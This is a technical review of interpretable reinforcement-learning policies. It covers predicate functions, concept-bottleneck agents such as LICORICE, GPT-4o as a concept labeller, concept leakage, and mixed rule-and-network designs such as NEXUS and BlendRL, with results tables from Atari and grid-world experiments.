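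A typical function is short. For an empty oxygen tank in Seaquest, *BlendRL* gives the example sigmoid((x − α)/γ), where x is the oxygen level from 0 to 100. With α = 25 and γ = −5, a level of 10 gives a truth value of 0.95 and a level of 90 gives almost 0. If γ were 5 instead, the rule "go up if the oxygen is empty" would look the same, but it would send the submarine to the surface at the wrong time because a nearly full tank would count as empty.

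*BlendRL* used a language model, GPT-4o, to write the predicates and their functions, giving it rules from an earlier system as an example. But *GRAIL*, a later paper with the same first author, calls BlendRL's functions hand-crafted, so people may have done more of this work than *BlendRL* suggests.

Much of this work has to be redone for each game, because the same word can require different code. Shindo and colleagues compare `left_of` in three games. In Seaquest, a diver can be to the left at any depth, since the submarine can move in all directions. In Kangaroo, a ladder to the left is useful only if it is on the player's floor, so the function also has to compare heights. In Skiing, the player has to pass between two flags, so the function must first find the pair ahead and compute their midpoint.

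## Concept labels: how many a policy needs and who supplies them

A person can teach a neural network a concept by example instead of writing a function for it. The person marks some screens as "door open" and others as "door closed", and the network learns to tell them apart. The correct concept values for a state are called its concept label. Labelling is easier than programming, but an agent visits millions of states during training, so somebody has to decide which ones to label.

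### A policy in two parts

A concept-bottleneck policy, such as a SCoBot, applies one function after another:

π(s) = f(g(s))

The concept predictor g turns the state, usually an image, into concept values. The second function, f, uses only those values to compute a probability for each action. In DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent fetches a key and opens a door to reach a goal, g estimates 12 concepts from a picture of the grid. They include the positions of the agent, the key and the door, whether the door is open, and whether the agent can move one cell to the right. If g misclassifies an open door as closed, f computes the action probabilities from that wrong value.

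The usual way to train both parts together, according to Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, is to minimize a joint loss:

L = L_RL + λ·L_concept

The first term falls as the agent learns to earn more reward. The second measures how far the predicted concepts are from the labels, and λ sets how much weight the labels get. With λ = 0, the 12 numbers could stand for anything that helps the agent win.

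In Ye and colleagues' experiments, f is a neural network with two layers of 64 units. A reader can see which facts the policy acts on, but not how it combines them. A fully readable second stage would need a tree or a set of rules in place of this network.

### Why an agent needs more labels than a classifier

A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own pictures, and they change as it improves, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed set that can be labelled once and reused throughout training. An untrained DoorKey agent wanders near its starting point and seldom opens the door. If all the labels are used on those early states, the concept predictor is trained on few examples of open doors and will be unreliable just when the agent learns to open them. DAgger dealt with the same problem by collecting new examples from each new student.

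The simplest solution is to label every state the agent visits. Renos Zabounidis and colleagues did this in 2023 for teams of agents with CPM (concept policy models), which minimizes the joint loss. When Ye and colleagues adapted CPM to single agents, it used between 1 million and 15 million labels per task. A simulator can easily supply that many labels, but a person can't.

### How LICORICE chooses what to label

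LICORICE starts with a fixed budget of labels, divides it into equal parts, and repeats four steps:

1. Let the current policy act, and keep a random sample of the states it visits. Successive screens are nearly identical, so labelling all of them would be wasteful.
2. Train several concept predictors on the labels collected so far, and request labels for the states where they disagree most.
3. Train the main concept predictor g on all the labels, then freeze it.
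4. Train f with PPO on the concept values that g produces, and use the resulting policy in the next round.

DoorKey has a budget of 300 labels, split evenly over two rounds. LICORICE collects ten candidates for each label and keeps about one visited state in ten, so in each round the agent visits about 15,000 states to produce 1,500 candidates for 150 labels. Five predictors then predict the concepts for each candidate. Their disagreement on a single concept is 1 minus the share of the most common prediction, so it is 0.4 if three predict "open" and two predict "closed", and 0 if all five agree. For continuous quantities such as speed, LICORICE uses the variance of the predictions. It requests labels in batches of 20 and retrains the five predictors after each batch.

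Boxing and Pong need more rounds, where f can get stuck in behavior it learned early in training. LICORICE therefore ends by training a new f from scratch, with a penalty for behaving differently from the old policy. Without the penalty, the new policy might reach states that the labels don't cover.

The next table compares LICORICE with CPM and with the best of three simpler methods that have the same label budget as LICORICE. Two of the simpler methods label states at the start of training. One labels the first states the agent encounters, and the other labels states where predictors disagree. The third method labels states at random times. Rewards are shown as percentages of the reward PPO achieves when given the correct concept values directly.

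| Task | Concepts | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, CPM | Reward, LICORICE | Reward, best simpler method | Wrong concepts, LICORICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole from images | 4 | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 36% | not comparable |
| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 89% | 5% |
| DynamicObstacles (dodge two moving balls) | 11 | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 96% | 5% |
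| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 98% | 24% |

The cart-pole concepts are continuous, so Ye and colleagues report a mean squared error (0.02) instead of an error rate. CPM earned 97% to 100% of the reward in every task, so LICORICE matched it with 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labels. The choice of states to label matters most in cart-pole and DoorKey. In the other three tasks, a simpler method did almost as well.

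The researchers removed one step at a time in every task except Pong to find out which step helped. Spending the whole budget in a single round cut the cart-pole reward to 53%. Keeping nearly identical states cut the DoorKey reward to 78%. Without selection by disagreement, the average reward in DynamicObstacles fell to 58%, with a standard deviation of 53 points over five runs. Two complete failures and three good runs would produce about these figures. In Boxing, the reward stayed at 98% or more whichever step was missing.

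The Pong results also show that a policy can earn high reward with inaccurate concepts. With 1,000 labels, LICORICE earned 99% of the reward, although 65% of its concept values were wrong. With 5,000, the reward barely rose, while the error fell to 24%. A Pong value counts as wrong unless it is exactly right, so many of these errors may be too small to affect play. But anyone who wants to trust the concept names has to measure the concept error separately.

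### What the labels would cost in working time

Each label gives the value of every concept in one state. If a person needed 5 seconds per label, 5,000 Pong labels would take about 7 hours. CPM's 10 million labels would take nearly 14,000 hours, or about 7 working years.

Five seconds per label is probably too short. A Pong label has seven values, including the paddle's acceleration and jerk, and the labeller has to compare four frames to get them all. At 5 seconds per value, the two totals rise to about 49 hours and 49 working years. Few people could judge the jerk by eye anyway, since it has 704 possible values.

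Ye and colleagues describe the setting as perfect human annotation, but no person supplied the labels. The labels for cart-pole and the two grid worlds came from the programs' source code, those for Boxing from OCAtari, and those for Pong from the reverse-engineered quantities in the VIPER experiments. The results therefore show how few labels can be enough when they are correct, but not how well the method copes with human errors such as confusing left and right.

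Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* that wrong labels lowered image-classification performance by as much as 25%. Some errors arise even when the labeller is careful. Training software often crops pictures at random, and a crop that cuts off a bird's tail makes the label "long tail" false for the cropped picture.

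The researchers propose a loss that corrects the predictor less for each label. If the predictor gives the labelled value a probability of p, the correction is proportional to (1 − p)² instead of the usual 1 − p. At p = 0.5, this halves the correction, but at p = 0.1 it only reduces it from 0.9 to 0.81, so a wrong label still has a strong effect on a predictor that was confidently right.

### GPT-4o as the labeller

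A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, could supply the labels instead of a person. Ye and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Whenever LICORICE needed a label, they sent GPT-4o the picture with written instructions, such as how to recognise an open door. To measure its accuracy, they compared its answers with the correct values on 50 states per run.

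| Task | Wrong labels from GPT-4o | Wrong concepts after training on them | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicObstacles | 13% | 13% | 88% |
| DoorKey | 30% | 31% | 83% |
| Boxing | 82% | 98% | 22% |
| Pong | 87% | 73% | 13% |
| Cart-pole from images | not comparable | not comparable | 6% |

GPT-4o was worst at identifying exact positions and at anything that required comparing frames. In Boxing, its error rate was 67% to 93%, depending on the coordinate, even though any answer within 5 pixels counted as correct. In cart-pole, it estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle well but not their velocities. Even in DoorKey, it was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open, compared with 50% for random guessing.

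PPO trains f on the values that g actually produces, so f can adapt to consistent mistakes. This may explain how an agent can earn 83% of the reward with such poor labels. If g always places the key one column too far left, f can learn to walk one column further right. The DoorKey figures fit this explanation, because the concept predictor was wrong about as often as GPT-4o. Random labelling mistakes would partly average out over many labels, but a predictor will learn consistent ones. The agent then plays well even though its "key position" concept gives the wrong column.

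More labels from GPT-4o didn't always help. In DoorKey, the reward rose from 71% with 100 labels to 83% with 300. In Boxing, it fell from 34% with 1,000 labels to 22% with 3,000.

These figures are two years old, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since. No published study seems to measure how accurately a model from 2025 or 2026 labels concepts for reinforcement learning. *CDE* (2025) describes a method that treats a vision-language model's output as noisy supervision, so that the policy doesn't depend on it directly. Its concepts are segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to an object. Masks work in many environments without new definitions, but a mask of a door doesn't show whether the door is open.

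*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent work, used GPT-5.1 to label concepts for a robot that chooses between skills such as "open the microwave" and "close the microwave". The robot learned from an expert's choices rather than through reinforcement learning.

A language model first proposed yes-or-no concepts for each task, such as "bread inside microwave". GPT-5.1 then labeled each concept as true or false in every training picture. A small network learned from these labels, so the robot doesn't need GPT-5.1 after training. A decision tree with at most seven levels learned to choose skills from the network's concept values.

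The researchers measured how far the robot got through a task before its first wrong choice. When the tree could also use the concepts from the previous step, it completed 95% of a task with a cola bottle and 85% of one with bread and a microwave. A vision-language model that chose the skills directly reached 20% and 68%. On the hardest task, brewing coffee by hand, the tree reached 37%. These scores measure the robot's choices, so they don't show how often GPT-5.1 labelled the concepts correctly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that its labels may be unreliable for subtle visual states and complex spatial relations.

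### Labelling a fraction of the images

Two 2026 papers on image recognition, not reinforcement learning, tested how well a concept predictor learns when only a small share of the pictures are labelled. Both use CLEVR, a set of 70,000 computer-generated pictures of simple objects that differ in size, shape, colour and material. The predictor also learns to rebuild every picture, including the unlabelled ones, from its internal description. This teaches it what the objects look like, so it needs the labels mainly to learn the names.

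The table shows the concept accuracy that *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) reports for different shares of labels.

| Share of pictures with labels | Size | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (700 pictures) | 88% | 71% | 22% |
| 15% | 97% | 84% | 79% |
| 100% | 99% | 93% | 91% |

The number of labels needed varies by concept, so an average across concepts can hide a useless one. The number also depends on the rule being learned. A program that learns logic rules found "contains a yellow sphere" with 1% of the labels, despite poor colour accuracy. It failed to find "a blue sphere is in front of a yellow cube" with 1% or 25% of the labels, but found it with 75%.

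That rule requires two correct colours and two correct shapes, as well as the positions. If errors are independent, all four values are right in about 48% of cases with 25% of the labels, and in about 64% with 75% of the labels. A policy whose rules combine several concepts would have the same problem.

In the follow-up *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*, Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026) gave more of the network's capacity to concepts that were lagging behind and started from DINOv2, a network that had already learned general visual features. Average accuracy on CLEVR was 77% with 1% of the labels and 94% with 15%. On photographs of skin lesions, accuracy was only 73% with 15% of the labels, and the network diagnosed 64% of cases correctly, so the CLEVR results may not carry over to real images.

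An agent can't use this method unchanged, because its set of images keeps changing. But it produces an almost unlimited number of unlabelled screens, which LICORICE uses only as candidates for labelling. Learning to reconstruct those screens as well might further reduce the number of labels needed.

### Choosing fewer concepts

A shorter list of concepts also saves work. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) calls a concept decision-relevant if an agent without it would confuse states that require different actions. In its example, four numbered states form a ring, and states 1 and 3 give a reward. The concept "the number is even" separates the rewarding states from the others. "The number is divisible by 3" groups state 1 with states 2 and 4, so the agent moves on from state 1 when it should stay. The agent can earn a return of 9.5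 with the first concept and 9.1 with the second.

Their algorithm takes a long list of candidates and selects at most k of them. It tries to ensure that states with the same selected concept values also have similar action values. If the largest remaining difference is ε, the policy loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99, this is 20,000ε, so the guarantee is very loose. Raman and colleagues report that in practice the algorithm recovers lists that people had compiled by hand, and that its policies perform as well or better. But the algorithm needs the value of every candidate concept in the sampled states, so somebody has to label or compute all of these values before it can shorten the list.

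The researchers also calculate how inaccurate predictors affect such a list. Suppose two states differ in only one concept, and the predictor is right with probability δ, independently in each state. The predictions differ if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability δ² + (1 − δ)². At 90% accuracy, this is 82%. At 70%, about GPT-4o's average in DoorKey, it is 58%, so the concept barely separates the two states.

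### Correcting a concept at run time

A person who notices a wrong concept value can overwrite it before the policy acts, which is called a concept intervention. Ye and colleagues show two DoorKey situations in which changing only the value of "door open" corrects the agent's action. Nothing needs retraining, because only the input to f changes.

In a larger test of interventions, they randomly changed each discrete concept value with a probability of 20%, which lowered the reward considerably. They then restored the correct values one concept at a time, starting with the most helpful, and the reward rose as they restored more. Both the errors and the corrections were artificial, so the test shows that the policy responds to its concepts but not that a person could find the errors in time.

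Wen and colleagues describe a real robot that chose to open a microwave door instead of closing it, although the bread was already inside. The tree showed that the value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, while the test required more than 0.578. Setting the value to 1 led to the correct choice.

An intervention corrects one decision but leaves the concept predictor unchanged, so the predictor may make the same mistake on the next screen. Repeated intervention is manageable for a robot that occasionally chooses a new skill, but not for a game agent that acts many times per second.

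Asking a person about only certain concepts would reduce the effort. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for image classification that chooses which concepts to ask about. It scores each concept by how uncertain its value is and how much it could change the answer, then subtracts a penalty for the effort of asking. With five questions per image, its accuracy on bird photographs and X-rays was 5% to 10% higher than that of competing methods.

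### When a concept carries more than its name

The microwave example also shows a problem with soft concept values, which are those between 0 and 1. A value of 0.555 seems to mean that the bread is probably inside, yet the tree treated it as a "no". A policy can use the exact size of a soft value in ways that the concept's name doesn't suggest, and information that reaches the policy this way is called leakage.

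*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an example in which a model must tell even handwritten digits from odd ones using only two concepts, "it is a 4" and "it is a 5". With hard values, meaning yes or no, a 7 and an 8 look identical because both answers are "no" for each. If all ten digits are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 60%, because the model can classify every 4 and 5 correctly but has only a 50% chance of being right on the other digits.

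Suppose the soft values are 0.01 and 0.02 for a typical 7 and 0.03 and 0.001 for a typical 8. Both digits still get two clear "no" answers, but a second network can use the decimals to tell them apart and score well above 60%. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that soft values preserve some of the structure of the original image, even when the concepts are uninformative.

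*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the correct answer, c the hard values, ĉ the soft values, and H the remaining uncertainty. In the digit example, the hard values leave 0.8 bits of uncertainty on average, so leakage can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 bits. Leakage is hard to estimate from real data. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a related measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the choice of classifier.

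*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, in which a concept's value reveals something about the correct answer beyond what the concept itself does, from inter-concept leakage, in which it reveals something about another concept. In a Seaquest policy, for example, "oxygen is low" might be 0.52 when a shark is on the left and 0.55 when it is on the right. A tree could then use the test "oxygen is low > 0.53" to tell which side the shark is on. A reader would think the submarine was responding to its oxygen when it was dodging the shark. Checking whether the oxygen prediction was correct wouldn't expose this, since both values round to 1.

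The joint loss encourages task leakage because its reward term also trains g, favouring concept values that help the agent whether or not they match the concepts' names. Wen and colleagues' method creates a similar incentive because part of its training loss rewards concept values that predict the right skill. LICORICE avoids this incentive by freezing g while f learns from reward. But *Promises and Pitfalls* reports that soft concept values leak even without joint training, and that leakage grows with the number of concepts, even if the concepts are random.

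In the grid worlds and in Boxing and Pong, LICORICE closes this channel by passing f only the hard, most likely value of each concept, without the decimals. It can't do this in cart-pole, because positions and velocities are continuous.

Hard values also remove information the policy may need. If nobody has defined a concept for sharks, a policy with soft values may still avoid them through leakage, while one with hard values will swim into them. A developer can therefore test for leakage by rounding a policy's soft values and running it again. If the return falls sharply, the policy was probably using information that its concepts don't cover.

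## Policies that mix rules with a neural network

A mixed policy uses rules or named concepts for the parts of a task where people have defined what matters, and a neural network for the rest. A Seaquest policy with no concept for sharks can then use the network to respond to them, rather than relying on information that leaks through its other concepts. In Kangaroo, rules can move the player to the next ladder, and a network can time the punch at a monkey.

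The designs differ in where they combine the rules with the network. Some policies take a few unnamed numbers as input alongside their named concepts. In others, a selector chooses which of several experts acts, based on the state. BlendRL runs two complete policies in parallel and adds up their action probabilities. Rules can also guide a network without choosing the final action, as in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), where logic rules suggest actions to a PPO agent in tasks such as DoorKey.

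### Unnamed units beside the concepts

In a concept-bottleneck policy, the second stage *f* sees only concept values. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relaxes this with a residual layer, a group of *k* unnamed units that bypasses the concepts:

π(s) = f(g(s), r(s))

Here g(s) holds the predicted concepts and r(s) holds the residual. If a Seaquest policy has concepts for oxygen and divers but none for sharks, training on reward can cause the residual to encode where the nearest shark is.

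The researchers conjecture that a larger residual makes the concept values less useful to a reader. With enough spare units, *f* could get all its information, including the oxygen level, from the residual without using the concepts. The concept values would still be accurate, because training compares them with labels, but they would no longer explain the actions.

*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discourages this duplication with a third term in the loss:

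L = w₁·L_PPO + w₂·L_belief + w₃·L_residual

The first two terms form the usual joint loss, with an agent's beliefs about its environment as the concepts. The third penalizes correlation between the concepts and the residual. But a residual can be uncorrelated with a concept and still carry information about it. If a concept takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and a residual unit holds its square, their correlation is zero, yet the unit is 0 exactly when the concept is 0.

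*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a fuller system. Its agents learn a world model (a network that predicts future states and rewards) with a concept bottleneck in the middle. The design includes a residual because nobody can realistically list every concept relevant to a task in advance. A robot's concepts might cover the objects in a scene, but not whether each object is visible or which one earns the reward.

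Each of the *k* concepts in this system is a vector of *m* numbers, and the residual is one more vector of the same size, so the policy and the prediction network receive m(k + 1) numbers. With 12 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, that would be 208 numbers, 192 for the named concepts and 16 for the unnamed residual. But the 16 numbers for a named concept such as "door open" can encode much more than whether the door is open.

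A residual can also weaken interventions. Suppose the concept predictor predicts a full oxygen tank when the tank is nearly empty, and a person corrects the value. If the residual also encodes the oxygen level, *f* receives contradictory inputs, and the submarine may stay underwater.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this problem by modelling concepts and residual jointly as a multivariate Gaussian distribution. When a person sets a concept to c\*, each residual unit that depends on it moves too. For one concept and one unit, the standard formula is

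new r = mean of r + Cov(r,c)/Var(c) × (c\* − mean of c)

Suppose the predicted means are 0.2 for the unit and −1 for the concept's score, the score's variance is 1, and the covariance is 0.6. Raising the score to 1 moves the unit from 0.2 to 1.4. In tests with incomplete concepts, the method predicted better than competing models and interventions still worked. Those tests used prediction tasks, not agents that act, and the residual remains unreadable even when it moves in the right direction.

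### Selectors over experts

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) presents NEXUS, which uses readable rules to choose between neural skills. In Seaquest, the skills are fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing. Each skill has its own network and reward function. A language model drafts the reward functions and the rules from the game's manual, and a person checks the code and adjusts thresholds and priorities.

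The agent chooses a skill anew at every step, and all the skills learn from every step, whichever one was active. This is possible because the skills use Q-learning, which can learn an action's value from a record of what happened next, no matter who chose the action. The rules for Seaquest are:

```
if oxygen is low or all divers are collected:   surface
else if an enemy is close:                      fight enemies
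else if a diver is available:                   rescue divers
else:                                           fight enemies
```

By the researchers' count, this policy has 4 rules with 4 conditions and needs 3 checks per decision on average. A NUDGE policy for Seaquest has 16 rules with 46 conditions and needs about 24 checks. But the count leaves out the neural skills, which now handle tasks that the missing rules would have covered, such as lining up with an enemy before firing.

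A second version lets the conditions for several skills hold at once. It always allows fighting, allows rescuing when a diver is available, and allows surfacing when oxygen is low or all divers are on board. A learned network then picks the allowed skill with the highest estimated return, so the submarine may keep fighting when oxygen is low. The first version always switches to the surfacing skill when oxygen is low, but its rule doesn't guarantee that the surfacing network will make the submarine go up.

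*Learning Two-Step Hybrid Policy for Graph-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a design "vertical" if the rules and the network both contribute to each decision, one after the other, and "horizontal" if rules handle some inputs and a network handles the rest. The distinction matters for safety because in NEXUS a network chooses every joystick movement and the rules only set its goal. Emunds and colleagues therefore claim to explain only why the agent selects a skill and what the skill's training rewards.

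NEXUS scored higher than neural baselines in Seaquest and rescued more divers, and it progressed further in Kangaroo. The skill rewards partly explain these gains, because they encode goals from the manual that the game's score doesn't reflect. A version with the same skill rewards but a neural selector instead of rules also did well in the normal games. When the researchers removed all enemies, it coped less well than the versions with rules, which even improved in Seaquest. All these tests used perfect object lists.

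The experts don't have to be neural networks. *MoËT* (Vasic and Petrovic, 2019) uses a linear formula to select among several decision trees. In one version, each decision comes from only one tree, so a computer can still verify the policy. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020), the experts choose actions by comparing the current state with a typical state from recorded play.

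*SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) used eight linear formulas as experts and another linear formula, the selector, to pick one of them at each step. After training, Vincze and colleagues fitted small decision trees to the selector's choices to make those choices easier to read. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the policy scored 4,224, compared with about 1,090 for the best competing readable method. On Swimmer it scored only 45, compared with about 280. The competitors' scores are approximate because Vincze and colleagues read them off published plots.

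Each decision on Walker2d uses 360 parameters, so the policy is readable only in a loose sense. Linear experts can split a complicated behavior into simpler parts, but they help only if the inputs already include every concept that matters.

Outside reinforcement learning, researchers have studied how many inputs to pass to the opaque model in horizontal mixing. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, train trees that can pass difficult inputs to an opaque model. Passing on more inputs makes the predictions more accurate but less interpretable. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) describes this trade-off with a transparency score, which is 0 for an opaque model alone and 1 for an interpretable model alone.

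The share of steps that the rules decide could be a misleading measure of an agent's transparency, because some steps matter far more than others. If rules handled 90% of the steps in Seaquest and a network handled the 10% with a shark nearby, the policy would count as 90% transparent, although the network made most of the decisions that could sink the submarine.

### BlendRL: a weighted sum of two policies

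BlendRL, which Hikaru Shindo and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, gives its two parts different descriptions of the same state. The neural policy receives the last few frames as pixels. The logic policy receives a list of objects from OCAtari with attributes such as position and orientation, and applies weighted rules like those in NUDGE. Each part computes a probability for every action, and the agent draws its action from the weighted sum

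π(a|s) = β·π_neural(a|s) + (1 − β)·π_logic(a|s)

The blending weight β lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state. Suppose a monkey approaches in Kangaroo. The network gives "punch" a probability of 0.8, while the rules give it 0 because none of them mentions punching. The mixed policy punches with probability 0.72 if β is 0.9, and 0.08 if β is 0.1.

Drawing an action from the sum is equivalent to choosing one of the two policies at random, the network with probability β, and drawing the action from that policy alone. Even at β = 0.1, at least one of the next 50 actions would almost certainly come from the network (1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%). *BlendRL* mentions that a hard switch at β = 0.5 could replace the sum.

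Another set of weighted rules determines β. These are the ones for Kangaroo, in plain words:

```
0.78   neural policy, if a monkey is close
0.51   neural policy, if a coconut is close
0.11   logic policy,  if nothing is around the player
```

The program multiplies each weight by the truth value of its condition and compares the support for the two policies.

PPO trains the network, the action-rule weights and the blending-rule weights together over 20 million steps. The critic is also mixed. One network estimates the value of a state from pixels and another from the object list, and β weights the two estimates as it does the policies.

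In this formula, raising β by a small amount changes an action's probability by that amount times (π_neural − π_logic). For "punch", this difference is 0.8, so if punching leads to high reward, PPO raises β in similar states and gives the network more control there. A change in the network's output affects the action's probability in proportion to β, so the effect is nine times as large at β = 0.9 as at β = 0.1. The network therefore learns mainly from the states where it has control, and may be poorly trained elsewhere.

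The paper's importance maps fit this explanation. When the network is in control, its maps are noisy but highlight relevant objects, such as a nearby monkey. The network's maps don't highlight the relevant objects at all when the rules are in control.

Joint training could also let one part take over completely. To prevent this, the researchers reward a high entropy of the blending weight:

H(β) = −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β)

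This is 0.69 at β = 0.5, 0.33 at β = 0.9 and 0.06 at β = 0.99. The term has little weight, with a coefficient of 0.01, but as a side effect it rewards mixing the two parts in every state, not just using both over an episode. A policy with β near 1 beside a monkey and near 0 everywhere else would be easiest to read, but it would earn almost none of this reward. Shindo and colleagues kept both the weighted sum and the entropy term in GRAIL.

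BlendRL also needs less memory for its logic rules than NUDGE. NUDGE's memory use grows with the number of filled-in rules multiplied by the number of facts. BlendRL stores the connections between rules and facts as a graph, so its memory use grows only with the sum of the two numbers. One graphics card could therefore run more than 500 copies of Seaquest in parallel instead of about 100.

### What people told GPT-4o

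GPT-4o wrote the rules, but people supplied most of their content in the instructions. For Seaquest, one instruction was to go left if the player is to the right of a visible diver and the submarine isn't full. GPT-4o translated this into logical notation. The blending rules also came from instructions, such as "If nothing is around the player, use the logic agent." People therefore decided when the network should act, and training adjusted only the weights.

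GPT-4o also received five example rules from NUDGE's policy for GetOut. The researchers varied these examples and asked for each rule set ten times. With three examples that described bad strategies in the correct notation, GPT-4o produced the right rules every time. With one such example, it succeeded nine times in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong but once in Seaquest. With none, it always failed, often because of the format. GPT-4o thus learned the notation from the examples and took the strategy from the instructions.

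To test how BlendRL copes with incomplete knowledge, the researchers left some of the player's abilities out of GPT-4o's instructions for writing the action rules: punching monkeys in Kangaroo, shooting enemies in Seaquest and jumping over barrels in Donkey Kong. A separate prompt for predicates does mention these abilities, but none of the printed action rules uses them, so the network had to learn them from reward.

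The main experiments used this condition throughout and did not compare agents with and without the facts. The results show that a network can fill such gaps, but not how much reward the agents lost because of the missing rules. The appendix attributes firing in Seaquest mainly to the logic part, which has no rule for firing, so the researchers may have swapped the two labels.

### How well BlendRL plays

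The table gives human-normalised scores, where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 100. DQN (deep Q-network) is a neural agent that learns action values.

| Game | BlendRL | NUDGE | SCoBots | Neural PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 474.4 | 112.1 | 149.7 | 26.1 | 98.4 |
| Seaquest | 94.7 | −3.6 | 52.2 | 14.8 | 61.3 |
| Donkey Kong | 48.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 28.4 | 3.5 |

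The NUDGE agents used the same action rules as BlendRL, so they had no rule for punching, shooting or jumping. This makes them a weak baseline, but the comparison shows the effect of adding a network to the same incomplete rules. On Seaquest, the score rose from worse than random to nearly the human reference.

The comparison with neural agents is less convincing because the PPO scores for Kangaroo and Seaquest match those of the weak neural policies in the SCoBots study. An older PPO score on Kangaroo, 13,297 points, is slightly higher than BlendRL's 12,619.

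The experiments also used modified versions of some games. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the first level repeats and the player starts at random positions, and in Kangaroo no coconuts fall from above. The SCoBots score for Kangaroo came from the earlier study, so comparing it directly with BlendRL's score is unreliable.

Seaquest was unmodified, but BlendRL's "nearly human" score there depends on a low human reference of 4,425 points. Delfosse and colleagues used 20,182 for the same game, which would lower the normalised score for BlendRL's 4,204 points from 94.7 to about 20. BlendRL still scored well above the other agents in the table.

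The researchers then removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong without retraining the agents. The average returns over ten runs were:

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlendRL | 187 ± 120 | 113 ± 106 | 263 ± 124 |
| Neural PPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The PPO agents had learned to earn points from enemies. In Seaquest, they mostly shot sharks and never refilled their oxygen, so they had nothing useful to do once the sharks were gone. BlendRL's rules still guided its agents to ladders and divers. But its results varied widely, and in Seaquest the spread was nearly as large as the average, so some runs probably earned very few points.

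It's also unclear how much performance BlendRL lost, because the paper's returns don't all use the same scale. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average return of 186 for trained Kangaroo agents whose raw score is above 12,000.

Making the blending rules readable didn't reduce reward in these experiments. When a neural network set β instead, the average return fell from 186 to 92 in Kangaroo and from 40 to 18 in Seaquest. The neural version also tended to use only one of the two policies.

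### What a reader can predict or prove

BlendRL's network acts near enemies, where a mistake can lose the agent a life. The rules handle walking to a ladder or swimming to a diver, tasks that are easier to check and usually less dangerous. In Seaquest, the network's share of control grows during training. More enemies appear as the score rises, so a better agent spends more of its time in states where the network takes over, and less of its play is readable.

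The rules for handing control to the network are themselves readable, which is an advantage over a purely neural policy. Someone who sees a monkey approaching can predict that the network will probably act, and anyone who wants the rules to stay in control near coconuts can delete one line.

Readable rules also allow a simple guarantee that the probability of an action is at least (1 − β)·π_logic, whatever the network does. If the rules give "up" a probability of 0.95, the submarine goes up with a probability of at least 0.855 when β is 0.1, but this minimum falls to 0.095 when β is 0.9. A proof about a whole episode that relied on the rules alone would have to allow for any action whenever an enemy is near, so it could establish hardly any useful claim about survival.

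In Seaquest, a nearby enemy counts toward using the network with a weight of 0.98, while low oxygen counts toward using the rules with a weight of only 0.02. When oxygen is low and an enemy is close, the network therefore largely determines whether the submarine surfaces.

A reader can't calculate β from these weights without knowing how the program converts them. Suppose both conditions are fully true and no others apply. β is 0.98 if it is calculated as the network's share of the total support, but 0.72 if it is calculated with a softmax. If oxygen is low and no enemy is near, the first method gives β = 0, so the rules choose every action. The softmax gives β = 0.495, so the network still chooses about half the actions.

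The hand-over to the network also depends on detecting the enemy. When the researchers hid each object with a probability between 10% and 50% at test time, the agents' returns fell considerably, and episodes in Seaquest became much shorter. If a shark goes undetected, the network doesn't take over to dodge it, and the rules that act instead include nothing about sharks.

Finally, a reader has to trust the function behind "close", because the rule looks the same whether or not that function is correct, as in the oxygen example with the wrong sign for γ. In the appendix code, the truth value of "close" is the sigmoid of the distance, multiplied by the detector's confidence that the object exists. This gives 0.5 for an enemy that touches the player and almost 1 for an enemy on the other side of the screen, the reverse of what the name suggests. The printed code may be a simplified version, since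 the trained agents do use the network near enemies.

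## Learning what a concept means from reward and language models

An agent could learn the function behind a predicate such as `left_of` while playing, so a programmer wouldn't have to rewrite it for every game. `left_of` has to compare heights in Kangaroo but not in Seaquest, and in Skiing it refers to the gate ahead.

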